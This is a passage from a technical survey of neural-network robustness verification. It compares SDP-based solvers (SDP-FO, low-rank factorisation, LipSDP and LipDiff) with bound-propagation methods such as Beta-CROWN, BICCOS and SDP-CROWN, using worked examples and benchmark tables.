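‖s − decoder(z)‖² ≤ τ for every code z in the box.

The value chosen for τ was 40.97, the median squared distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a change of this size alters each pixel by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is clearly visible noise.

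On 100 test images, the share SDP-FO verified closely matched the upper limit from PGD for α up to about 0.1. SDP-FO still verified half the images at α = 0.5, about 50 times the radius at which interval arithmetic verified half (α ≈ 0.01). Each query took under 7 hours on the P100. Each image and radius needs only one query because this task has no wrong classes to rule out.

The factor of 50 is relative to interval arithmetic, the weakest available method, which adds up the worst error for each output pixel even though no single code may produce all of them. The experiment has no LP or CROWN baseline. The closeness to PGD is better evidence, because it limits how much any other verifier could have improved on SDP-FO at small radii.

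Even at α = 0.5, the certificate covers only small disturbances of the mean code, and few of the codes that the encoder would sample. The encoder's last layer has 16 outputs, which suggests eight latent numbers with a mean and a standard deviation each. A normally distributed number falls within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time, so eight independent ones all do so only about once in 2,200 draws.

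### Looser bounds on larger networks

SDP-FO uses little enough memory to run on much larger networks, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that its bounds become loose on them. They cite the wider gaps on CNN-B and preliminary experiments in which the gap kept growing with network size. They conclude that further progress needs a better formulation or a better optimiser, but don't say which.

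The fairest comparison is between networks with the same kind of training. For Adv training, the undecided share rises from 14.2 points on CNN-A to 31.2 on CNN-B at 2.2/255, and from 9.4 to 16.0 at 4.4/255, so it roughly doubles when the number of activations does. At 2.2/255, verified accuracy falls from 39.6% to 32.8% even though the larger network withstands more attacks. However, the CNN-A figure is one of the suspicious duplicates.

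CNN-A and CNN-B have the same number of layers, so depth can't be the reason, but it would matter for other large networks. Zhang illustrates the problem with a network that applies a ReLU twice to a single number. The second ReLU doesn't change the output, but it replaces a convex constraint in the geometry of the SDP with a non-convex one, which makes it harder for the relaxation to be tight.

Some evidence suggests that the larger network is harder for relaxations in general. For the pair trained at 4.4/255, the LP's verified accuracy drops from 38.9% on the smaller network to 20.4% on the larger one, while PGD accuracy rises from 49.4% to 62.0%. The LP doesn't use SDP-FO's optimiser, so the optimiser can't explain this drop. Interval arithmetic and CROWN also sum more terms when layers are wider, which may loosen the intermediate bounds. These bounds made a large difference on MLP-Adv.

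The optimiser could still cause part of the gap. An error in the smallest eigenvalue is multiplied by (N + 1)/2, so the same error loosens the bound twice as much on CNN-B as on CNN-A, and both networks had the same limit of 150,000 steps. The small optimisation gap on MLP-Adv is weak evidence about a network with almost 20 times as many activations. Some of the undecided images may also have adversarial examples that PGD missed. That can't explain all of the undecided images on CNN-B-Adv, because later verifiers certified a larger share of images there than SDP-FO did.

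The tightness of SDP-FO's bounds depends on more than the number of activations, and probably also on how far the allowed inputs can push each one. The autoencoder's decoder has about 10,000 activations by the paper's count, as many as CNN-A on CIFAR-10, yet SDP-FO's results on the autoencoder stayed close to PGD's at small radii. To find out how much the optimiser contributes to the looseness on CNN-B, one could continue the undecided runs well beyond 150,000 steps, separately restart them with tighter bounds in place of CROWN's, and compare how much each change lowers SDP-FO's bounds.

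## Other memory-saving solvers: low-rank factorisation and Lipschitz bounds

SDP-FO saves memory by working on the dual, so it never stores the primal matrix P. Low-rank factorisation keeps the primal problem but stores P in compressed form. Lipschitz bounds limit how fast the network's output can change anywhere, so a few bounds per network can replace nine queries per image.

### A matrix stored as a few columns

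Burer and Monteiro proposed in 2003 to replace the unknown matrix of an SDP with a product YYᵀ. In the network problem, Y has N + 1 rows but only r columns. With 10,000 activations and r = 10, Y takes 0.8 MB in double precision, while the distinct entries of P take 400 MB. YYᵀ can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the solver also doesn't have to enforce the matrix condition.

We fix the top row of Y at (1, 0, …, 0) and write the row for activation i as a number uᵢ followed by a vector vᵢ of length r − 1. Then P[xᵢ] = uᵢ and P[xᵢxⱼ] = uᵢuⱼ + vᵢ·vⱼ. If we read P as a probability distribution over activations, as before, uᵢ is the average of xᵢ and vᵢ describes how xᵢ varies around it. When r = 1 nothing varies and the problem is the original verification query, while r = N + 1 gives the full SDP. The optimum never decreases as r grows, so for any r it lies between the true worst case and the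 SDP's bound.

Low-rank factorisation makes the problem non-convex, so a solver that climbs step by step can stop at a local maximum, where no nearby point is better but a distant one is. The SDP's maximum bounds the worst case only because no feasible point exceeds it, which isn't guaranteed for a local maximum.

In the earlier one-neuron example, y = ReLU(x) and φ = 2y − x = |x|. If x instead ranges from −½ to 1, the true maximum of φ is 1. With r = 1, the point x = −½ is a local maximum with value ½, so a verifier that used ½ as an upper bound would be wrong.

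A second column removes this trap. The box constraint lets x vary once its average m exceeds −½, and the best objective for each m is √(½ + ½m). This rises steadily from ½ to 1, so a solver can climb from the false maximum to the true one.

### From a local maximum to a valid bound

In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang apply this factorisation to the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues. A nonlinear solver returns multipliers along with its solution. The Lagrangian dual is the same for every r, so after the same eigenvalue repair that SDP-FO uses, these multipliers also give a valid bound for the network.

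At the false maximum x = −½, one set of multipliers has 4 on y(y − x) and ⅔ on the box constraint. Writing ½ − 𝓛 as vᵀSv with v = (1, x, y) gives

S = [[1/6, 1/3, −1], [1/3, 2/3, −2], [−1, −2, 4]],

whose smallest eigenvalue is −0.323. The relaxed matrix has a trace of at most 3, so the valid bound is ½ + 3 × 0.323 = 1.47. This is loose, but it is above the true maximum, and the negative eigenvalue is a warning that ½ may be too low.

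Sharing one dual also limits how tight a bound the method can certify. Chiu and Zhang point out that the low-rank problem is at least as tight as the SDP, but the certified bound comes from the SDP's dual, so it can't be lower than the SDP's optimum.

For one image and one wrong class, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack, use the resulting activations as the averages uᵢ, and fill the vectors vᵢ with small random numbers.
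2. Solve the factorised problem with Knitro, a general-purpose nonlinear solver.
3. Check that the constraints hold and that the gradient of the Lagrangian is close to zero.
4. Set any negative inequality multipliers to zero and compute the smallest eigenvalue. If it is close enough to zero, return the repaired bound.
5. Otherwise, use the eigenvector to add a column to Y, and go back to step 2 from there.

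Knitro takes interior-point steps, so this is not a first-order method, but it solves for about N × r unknowns rather than N²/2. In step 5, the extra column turns the local optimum into a saddle point, from which the solver can improve. (The theorem in the main text adds two terms to form this column, but its proof correctly subtracts them.) The method is guaranteed to reach the SDP's optimum only if r is on the order of √N, but Chiu and Zhang report that r ≤ 10 was enough to reduce the gap between primal and dual values to about 10⁻⁸.

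The repair also needs a limit on the trace of the relaxed matrix. Chiu and Zhang assume this limit is large enough, but for a real certificate one would have to derive it from the activation bounds.

### The nonzero-preactivation condition

The eigenvalue test is conclusive only if the multipliers at the solution are unique. Chiu and Zhang prove uniqueness under a "nonzero preactivation" condition. It requires each neuron's average input to be nonzero, which keeps the solution away from the kink in the ReLU, and each neuron's input to vary, so the corresponding combination of the vectors vᵢ can't be zero.

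They call this mild, but the second part fails in an important case. If the relaxation is exact and has a single solution, that solution is a real input, and nothing varies there. If the solver reaches the true maximum x = y = 1 in the example, the optimality conditions hold for any weight b ≥ 0 on the constraint y ≥ x, with weights of 2 + b on y(y − x) and ⅔ on the box. The eigenvalue test passes only if b ≤ ⅔, even though the point is the same for every b. A failed test therefore doesn't always mean the solver stopped at a false maximum.

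### Results on small digit classifiers

Chiu and Zhang tested three digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They ran a plain version of their method, BM, and BM-Full, which adds box constraints on the hidden neurons. They computed the bounds for these constraints by solving linear programs for each neuron. They compared these with LP-Full, an LP verifier that uses the same neuron bounds, and α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with a branching search and had a limit of 300 seconds.

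The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 correctly classified ones, and the average time per image. "Adv" is the network trained on PGD attacks, and "Nor" is the one trained normally. The PGD column counts the images on which the attack failed.

| Network, perturbation and radius | PGD | BM-Full | BM | α,β-CROWN | LP-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv, Euclidean, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
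| Adv, Euclidean, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Nor, Euclidean, 0.5 | 732 | 696 (127 s) | 534 (27 s) | 424 (159 s) | 232 (16 s) |
| Adv, per pixel, 0.10 | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 760 (124 s) | 791 (2 s) | 314 (16 s) |
| Adv, per pixel, 0.15 | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 366 (125 s) | 535 (22 s) | 11 (15 s) |
| Nor, per pixel, 0.05 | 401 | 267 (229 s) | 127 (154 s) | 238 (43 s) | 10 (5 s) |

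The first row is the main result, with only 12 images undecided. Chiu and Zhang report it as a certified accuracy of 76.2%. But the count covers only correctly classified images, and the network's test accuracy is 96.67%, so verified accuracy as defined earlier would be closer to 74%.

Their claim to have almost closed the gap to exact certification holds much better for Euclidean perturbations than for per-pixel ones. At a per-pixel radius of 0.15, BM-Full left 142 images undecided. On the adversarially trained network, α,β-CROWN matched or beat BM-Full at every per-pixel radius they tested and ran much faster, but BM-Full certified more images on the normally trained network.

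These tests ran on a laptop, which is a good sign for memory use. But even the deepest network in the paper, with nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, has only 1,684 activations, against about 20,000 for the largest network used with SDP-FO. Neither the method's memory advantage nor the running time of a general nonlinear solver has been tested at that larger size.

### A tighter relaxation with many sets of multipliers

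In *(DNN)<sup>2</sup>*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) apply the factorisation to a tighter relaxation. They write each neuron's input as its positive part (the activation) minus its negative part, where both parts are non-negative and their product must be zero. They also use non-negative slack variables to turn the inequalities that define the input set into equations. All the unknowns and their pairwise products are then non-negative, so the relaxation can require every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. A matrix that also has no negative eigenvalues is called doubly non-negative.

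This relaxation still has a gap in general. Brown and colleagues proved in 2022 that the gap closes if the matrix is required to be completely positive, meaning that it equals BBᵀ for some B with no negative entries. However, even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The extra constraints make the multipliers non-unique. Suppose a neuron is inactive, so its row in Y is zero. Its products with all the other unknowns are then zero, so the non-negativity constraints on those products all hold with equality. The gradient of each constraint involves only that neuron's row, which has r entries. With r = 2, hundreds of gradients lie in a two-dimensional space, so they can't be linearly independent, and the solver can distribute weight among them in infinitely many ways. Some choices pass the eigenvalue test and others fail it, as with the weight b in the one-neuron example.

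Zhang and colleagues therefore search for multipliers that pass the test. They hold the solver's point fixed and maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix over all multipliers that satisfy the optimality conditions there. If the maximum is zero or more, the point is a global optimum of the relaxation. If the maximum is negative and a condition such as Slater's holds, the point is not a global optimum. In practice, they relax the optimality conditions slightly because the nonlinear solver satisfies them only approximately.

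One experiment used 100 small networks with random weights, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output. With r = 2, the factorised solver found the global optimum in 95% of the queries, and the search certified each of these. On other small networks, with varying widths and depths, the solver found the global optimum in 84% to 100% of the queries. The search never certified a point that wasn't optimal. In 0.075% of the queries, it failed to certify an optimal point because it ran out of time.

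When r = 2, each row of Y is a vector in the plane. If no two of these vectors have a negative dot product, they all fit within a right angle. Rotating them into the positive quadrant gives a Y with no negative entries, so the matrix is completely positive. By Brown and colleagues' theorem, the best rank-2 value is therefore the true worst case. The 95% is the share of runs in which a local solver found this value. The other runs gave values on the unsafe side of the true worst case, so a verifier could not use them without the certificate.

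The certificate search does not save memory, because it is an SDP of the same size as the unfactorised relaxation. Zhang and colleagues solved it with MOSEK, an interior-point solver. In their scaling test, solving the unfactorised relaxation directly ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 inputs, 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons and 11 outputs, so the certificate search would probably run out of memory at that size too. They leave a scalable search to future work, and note that it could stop early because any multipliers that pass the test are sufficient.

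The number of constraints is another obstacle. With 10,000 activations, the matrix would have at least 20,000 rows, and about 200 million pairs of unknowns would each need a non-negativity constraint and a multiplier. A practical solver would have to leave out most of these constraints at first, then add those that its solution violates.

### Bounding the slope of a whole network

A Lipschitz constant of a function f is a number L such that

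‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Computing the smallest such L for a neural network is NP-hard. An easy upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. This product is often far too high, because it assumes every layer stretches the same change as much as possible.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an SDP called LipSDP that gives better bounds. When the input to a ReLU changes by d, the output changes by some amount between 0 and d. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = vσ(Wx + b₀) + b₁, where σ is the activation function and v is a row vector. If the input changes by Δx and the hidden activations by Δz, each neuron satisfies

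Δzᵢ(Δzᵢ − WᵢΔx) ≤ 0,

where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W. This has the same form as the ReLU constraint y(y − x) ≤ 0, but it applies to changes in the values rather than the values themselves. LipSDP gives each neuron a weight τᵢ ≥ 0 and minimises ζ subject to the condition that the matrix

[[−ζI, Wᵀdiag(τ)], [diag(τ)W, −2 diag(τ) + vᵀv]]

has no positive eigenvalue. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by (Δx, Δz) gives

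(vΔz)² − ζ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ τᵢΔzᵢ(WᵢΔx − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0.

The last sum is never negative, so |vΔz| ≤ √ζ‖Δx‖, and √ζ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Both weight vectors have length √2, so the product of their norms is 2. With ζ = 1 and both weights τᵢ equal to 1, the LipSDP matrix has one negative eigenvalue and two zero eigenvalues, so LipSDP gives a bound of 1, which is exact. LipSDP accounts for the two neurons' inputs always changing in opposite directions, which prevents the changes in their outputs from reinforcing each other.

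One variant of LipSDP in the original paper is unsound. To tighten the bound, Fazlyab and colleagues added constraints for pairs of neurons, assuming that the difference between two output changes always lies between zero and the difference between the input changes. Suppose one neuron's input rises from −1 to 0 and another's from 0 to ½. The first output doesn't change and the second rises by ½, so the difference between the output changes is −½, while the difference between the input changes is ½. The pairwise constraint described earlier for robustness queries is valid because it compares two neurons at the same network input. The versions of LipSDP with one weight per neuron or per layer are the better choice because they omit the faulty constraints.

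### LipDiff: the eigenvalue form of LipSDP

Inspired by SDP-FO, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*. Their solver, LipDiff, uses the same kind of eigenvalue penalty as SDP-FO. The penalty factor must again be at least as large as the trace of the primal matrix, but LipSDP puts no explicit limit on that trace.

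They obtained a limit by adding redundant constraints. If ‖Δx‖ ≤ 1, then Δzⱼ² can't exceed aⱼ, the squared length of the j-th row of W. The trace, 1 + ‖Δx‖² + ‖Δz‖², is therefore at most 2 + Σaⱼ. With a multiplier μⱼ for each of these new constraints and γ for ‖Δx‖ ≤ 1, LipDiff minimises

ζ + (2 + Σaⱼ) max(λ_max(C), 0)

over non-negative ζ, γ, τ and μ, where

C = [[Σaⱼμⱼ + γ − ζ, 0, v], [0, −γI, Wᵀdiag(τ)], [vᵀ, diag(τ)W, −2 diag(τ) − diag(μ)]].

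Half of the resulting value is the Lipschitz bound. The repair works as in SDP-FO. If the largest eigenvalue of C is α > 0, raising γ and every μⱼ by α, and ζ by (2 + Σaⱼ)α, subtracts αI from C. Every choice of variables therefore gives a valid bound. Wang and colleagues prove that the redundant constraints don't change the optimum.

The starting point makes a large difference. For one hidden layer, LipDiff starts with μ = 0, every τᵢ = ‖v‖/‖W‖, γ = ‖v‖‖W‖ and ζ = 2‖v‖‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. This point satisfies the matrix condition and gives the norm product ‖v‖‖W‖ as the bound, so the final bound can't be worse than the norm product if the solver keeps its best value. For |x|, LipDiff starts at a bound of 2, and lowering γ from 2 to 1 and ζ from 4 to 2 gives the exact Lipschitz constant of 1.

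| Network | Rows in C | Norm product | LipSDP with MOSEK | LipDiff | LipDiff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | Out of memory | 14.76 | 3 min |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | Out of memory | 14.82 | 46 min |
| AlexNet, fully connected part | 17,409 | 67.77 | Not run | 22.41 | Not given |
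| AlexNet, last three convolutional layers | 140,609 | 2,886.73 | Not run | 2,354.77 | Not given |

The first three rows are for a single class score. The code page of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) includes a sample run on the same small digit classifier, in which LipDiff, the first-order method, reached a bound of 4.979 in 9.8 seconds and LipSDP reached 4.822 in 47.0 seconds. LipDiff's bound is about 3% looser and took about a fifth of the time, although LipDiff ran on a GPU. From a random starting point, LipDiff ended at 2,202 on the convolutional digit network and 1,732 on the CIFAR-10 network, bounds so much looser than the norm products that they are useless.

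The same experiments included SCS, a general-purpose first-order solver. On a digit network with two hidden layers, SCS gave 7.38, slightly below MOSEK's 7.43. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the lower figure was a valid bound. LipDiff with exact eigenvalues gave 7.51, which was looser but guaranteed to be valid.

LipDiff's memory use is less impressive than SDP-FO's. From the first row of the table to the third, the number of rows in C grows 22-fold, and memory grows roughly quadratically, by about 500-fold, from 118 MB to 60 GB. The implementation builds the full matrix to compute exact eigenvalues, even though it also has a sparse routine for the Lanczos products. On the CIFAR-10 network, that routine cut the running time by almost 90%.

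Wang and colleagues applied LipDiff to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 1,000 output classes. No one had previously scaled LipSDP to a network for the ImageNet dataset. They split AlexNet into parts, bounded two of them with LipDiff, and multiplied the results, for an overall bound 73% lower than the norm product. But for the three convolutional layers they had only a Lanczos estimate, from 9,200 iterations, because the matrix would take 158 GB in double precision and was too large for an exact check. The figure of 2,354.77 is therefore not a proven bound.

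It would also be of little use for certification. The two improved figures multiply to about 53,000, before counting AlexNet's earlier layers. Unless those layers considerably reduce the size of input changes, even a gap of 10 between two class scores would certify a Euclidean radius of only about 0.0002.

### Working layer by layer

The LipSDP matrix has non-zero blocks only within a layer and between neighbouring layers. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use this to split the condition on the full matrix exactly into a sequence of conditions, each the size of one layer. They then choose the weights τ one layer at a time, looking only at the next layer's weight matrix. This can miss the best overall combination of τ values, but it requires solving only one small SDP per hidden layer.

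A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all the neurons in a layer the same weight and computes that weight from a formula, so it needs no SDP solver. On a random network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, it took 15.6 seconds. The version that solves small SDPs exceeded its 30-minute limit once the layers reached 300 neurons.

Xu and Sivaranjani also ran LipDiff on random networks and got bounds 10 to 100 times the norm product on moderately sized networks, and up to a million times on networks with 50 layers. LipDiff can produce such bounds despite its guarantee because the published pseudocode returns the final value of the objective, not the lowest, so a run with badly chosen steps can end far above its starting point.

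This is more likely in deep networks, because the limit on each neuron's change includes the squared spectral norms of all the earlier layers. If each layer can double the length of a change, the neurons' contributions to the penalty factor grow fourfold with each layer, and so does the effect of a small positive eigenvalue. Keeping the lowest value would restore the guarantee, but might not improve much on the norm product.

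*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that the norm product and ECLipsE-Fast each correspond to a feasible point of LipSDP, and gives formulas for other feasible points. One formula multiplies each layer's ECLipsE-Fast weight by a factor c between 0 and 2. Others use Gershgorin's theorem, which avoids computing a spectral norm for each layer. Every formula gives a valid bound, so a user can compute all the bounds and keep the lowest.

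In the |x| example, the bound with factor c is √(2/c). ECLipsE-Fast uses c = 1 and gives 1.41, while c close to 2 gives nearly 1. No formula is best for every network. Syed and Hu report consistent improvements over ECLipsE-Fast, but if a network is small enough for LipSDP, solving the SDP gives the tightest bound in this family.

For fully connected networks, it therefore makes sense to try the formulas first. Convolutional layers are harder for the formulas because ECLipsE treats each layer as a large dense matrix, whereas LipDiff can at least exploit sparsity in its matrix-vector products.

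### One bound for every image

Certifying an image with a Lipschitz bound uses the difference between the right class's score and a wrong class's score. If the right class leads by m, and the difference can change by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, no perturbation shorter than m/L can make the wrong class win. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so 45 Lipschitz bounds cover every possible image. Certifying an image then takes one forward pass and nine divisions instead of nine SDP-FO runs. The final eigenvalue check also happens only 45 times, however many images there are.

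The drawback is that L must cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. A per-image query can take into account that many neurons never switch within a small box around the image, but LipSDP can't, because it allows every neuron any slope between 0 and 1. For the small digit classifier, Wang and colleagues found a largest slope of 1.57 across 500,000 sampled inputs, while LipSDP's bound was 4.82, so the true constant could be anywhere between the two.

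Per-pixel perturbations make the comparison worse. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to ε, the whole change can have a Euclidean length of 28ε, which is 2.8 at ε = 0.1. With L = 4.82, the correct class would need a lead of about 13.5. For 32-by-32 colour images, the factor rises from 28 to 55.

A global Lipschitz bound can still be used as a first filter to certify images with a large classification margin with almost no extra computation, so that only the rest need a per-image verifier.

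## Choosing between a first-order SDP solver and bound propagation

One argument for SDP-FO in 2020 was that linear programs certified almost nothing on several verification-agnostic networks. Bound propagation has since outperformed SDP-FO on seven of those networks, at least when the attacker may change each pixel independently. For perturbations limited by Euclidean length, SDPs are still useful, mainly for improving the linear bounds inside bound propagation.

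### Optimised lines and split neurons

CROWN bounds each ReLU whose input z can have either sign between two straight lines. The upper line is the upper edge of the LP triangle, and the lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Every such slope gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as SDP-FO improves its multipliers. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that with fixed activation ranges the best slopes give exactly the LP bound. α-CROWN can do slightly better than the LP by tightening the ranges during the same optimisation.

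To get well below the LP bound, a verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. It picks a neuron whose input z can have either sign and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation there. The property holds if it holds in every case, and the verifier splits again wherever the bound is still too high.

The earlier pair z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows the effect. With ε = 1, the LP bound on z₁ + z₂ is 3, the SDP bound is 2.41 and the true maximum is 2. A verifier can split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ and then, where that is positive, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ + x₂ is negative, z₁ is zero and the upper line for z₂ is ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which is at most 2. On the other two pieces the objective is 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, each at most 2, so the two splits give the exact maximum.

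Each split also adds an inequality, which plain CROWN does not use. Beta-CROWN attaches a non-negative multiplier β to it. For example, the maximum of 2x₁ + x₂ over the whole box is 3. On the piece where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) can't lower the objective. With β = 1 the objective becomes x₁, and its maximum over the box is 1, which is also the true maximum on the piece. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so this optimisation can also stop early.

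Splitting on k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ pieces, but a GPU can bound many of them at once. At any point in the search, the highest bound over the remaining pieces is valid for the whole query. Given enough time, the search proves or disproves the queried property of a ReLU network, which a single relaxation can't do. It also needs no eigenvalue check at the end, although rounding errors still matter.

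### The 2020 networks again

Wang and colleagues ran Beta-CROWN on seven of the convolutional networks that Dathathri and colleagues had used, at the same radii, 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the six CIFAR-10 networks. The test images match only in part, because Wang and colleagues used the first 200 and quoted SDP-FO's published figures, which come from 500. The table therefore gives the PGD accuracy for each set. All accuracies are percentages.

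| Network | PGD, 500 images | SDP-FO | Time per image | PGD, 200 images | Beta-CROWN | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST | 80.0 | 43.4 | over 20 h | 76.5 | 70.5 | 21 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 64.0 | 32.8 | over 25 h | 65.0 | 46.5 | 32 s |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 62.0 | 46.0 | over 25 h | 63.5 | 54.0 | 12 s |
| CNN-A-Adv | 53.8 | 39.6 | over 25 h | 50.0 | 44.0 | 6 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.4 | 40.0 | over 25 h | 49.5 | 46.0 | 6 s |
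| CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 39.6 | over 25 h | 53.0 | 41.5 | 50 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 55.6 | 47.8 | over 25 h | 57.5 | 50.5 | 6 s |

Beta-CROWN leads in all seven rows. With 200 images, sampling error is about ±7 points, so each of the small leads on the CNN-A networks for CIFAR-10 is weak evidence by itself. The leads of 27 points on MNIST and 14 on CNN-B-Adv are too large to be chance. Beta-CROWN also has a lower undecided share in every row, a measure that partly corrects for the different images. On MNIST, its undecided share is 6.0 points, compared with 36.6 for the SDP solver.

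The times for SDP-FO are less reliable. Wang and colleagues multiply 2 to 3 hours per query by the number of classes, but 3 hours was the maximum and most queries finished sooner, so the claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude is probably too high for an average image.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the solvers on the same queries. They bounded the score of the strongest wrong class for 100 random images on each of two networks, the MNIST CNN-A-Adv and CNN-B-Adv. Beta-CROWN's bound was tighter on every image, and it took 3 minutes, compared with an average of 178 minutes for SDP-FO. This speedup of about 60 times is the fairest figure available for hard queries.

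Neither experiment separates the effect of the SDP relaxation from the effect of how it was run in 2020. Plain CROWN, with no optimisation or splitting, certified 21.5% of images on CNN-B-Adv, while the LP of Dathathri and colleagues certified 2.2%. An LP can't be looser than CROWN when both use the same activation ranges, so their LP must have used much wider ranges, probably from interval arithmetic. If SDP-FO used the same wide ranges on these networks, tighter ones would probably have helped it too, as they did on the four-layer MNIST classifier.

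Still, methods without splitting were competitive with SDP-FO. On CNN-A-Adv-4, plain CROWN certified 41.5% of images at 0.7 seconds per image and left 8.0 percentage points undecided, compared with 9.4 for SDP-FO. PRIMA, which adds linear constraints on groups of neurons, left fewer points undecided than SDP-FO on five of the seven networks, taking 5 to 344 seconds per image.

### Cuts and clipping

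Later work has closed most of the remaining gap. BICCOS adds cutting planes, linear inequalities that link several neurons and exclude combinations the search has already dealt with. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) also uses the inequalities from each split to shrink the input box. For example, if both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, neither input can be negative, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its size. The verifier then recomputes the activation ranges over the smaller box from linear bounds it has already stored. On one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per piece, while a new propagation could take 10 seconds.

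Zhou and colleagues tested the same seven networks. Their PGD figures are identical to those of Wang and colleagues in every row, so they almost certainly used the same 200 images.

| Network | PGD | Beta-CROWN, rerun | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST | 76.5 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 0.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 13.5 |
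| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 3.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 1.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 5.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 1.0 |

With clipping, the average time was between 1 and 8 seconds per image, counting only the images that the verifier certified. Images it fails to certify take longer because they run to the time limit.

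These results refute the claim that verification-agnostic networks need SDP relaxations, at least for adversarially trained networks of this size under per-pixel perturbations. A single LP relaxation is too weak for many of these networks, but thousands of slightly different linear relaxations, each covering one piece of the problem, do better than a single SDP relaxation.

There is less evidence for networks trained without any defence, because all seven networks had adversarial training. On Chiu and Zhang's small, normally trained digit classifier, their factorised SDP solver certified slightly more images under per-pixel perturbations than α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on Beta-CROWN. That comparison predates clipping, so the ranking might now differ. Normal training tends to leave more neurons undecided, which makes splitting less effective, so an SDP is worth trying on a small network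 of this kind.

### Why a Euclidean budget is different

Bound propagation works poorly when the attacker may move the input by a total Euclidean distance ρ, so that a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. It computes a range for each neuron and draws lines that are valid whenever all the neurons stay within their ranges, even if they reach their limits together. The box surrounding an n-dimensional ball of radius ρ has corners at a distance of √n·ρ from the centre, which for a 32-by-32 colour image is about 55 times as far as the attacker can move the input.

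SDP-CROWN, from the 2025 paper by Chiu and colleagues, keeps the slopes of CROWN's lines but recomputes their constant term, or offset, for the ball. Suppose the backward pass has reached a layer where the objective is cᵀReLU(z), and that z lies within a distance ρ of a centre ẑ. The aim is an upper bound of the form gᵀz + h. For any λ > 0, this offset is valid:

h = ½λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/2λ) Σ max(cᵢ − gᵢ + λẑᵢ, gᵢ − λẑᵢ, 0)².

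Chiu and colleagues state the corresponding lower bound and derive it from an SDP. They write each entry of z as its positive part minus its negative part, give each neuron a 3-by-3 matrix, and link the neurons only through the ball constraint. The dual is simple enough to solve by hand.

There is also a direct proof by weak duality. Adding ½λ(ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖²) to cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz can't lower its value anywhere in the ball, and the result is a sum of terms, one for each zᵢ. For positive zᵢ the term is (cᵢ − gᵢ + λẑᵢ)zᵢ − ½λzᵢ², and for negative zᵢ it is (gᵢ − λẑᵢ)|zᵢ| − ½λzᵢ². Maximising each term gives the formula for h. The multiplier λ is the only new parameter in the layer, whereas an SDP that coupled all the neurons directly would need about n². The verifier optimises λ together with CROWN's slopes.

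For example, the maximum of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc around zero is √2 (about 1.414). CROWN's linear upper bounds add up to ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, which reaches 1.707 on the disc. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes at ½ but changes the offset to ½(λ + 1/(2λ)). This offset has a minimum of 0.707 at λ = 0.707, which gives an exact bound of 1.414.

When the ball is centred at zero, CROWN's offset is ρ times the sum of the absolute values of certain slopes, and SDP-CROWN's is ρ times their Euclidean length. CROWN's offset is therefore at most √n times SDP-CROWN's, and it reaches that limit when all n slopes are equal. This proof covers one ReLU layer with a ball centred at zero, and the evidence for a gain on whole networks is experimental.

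### Results on retrained networks

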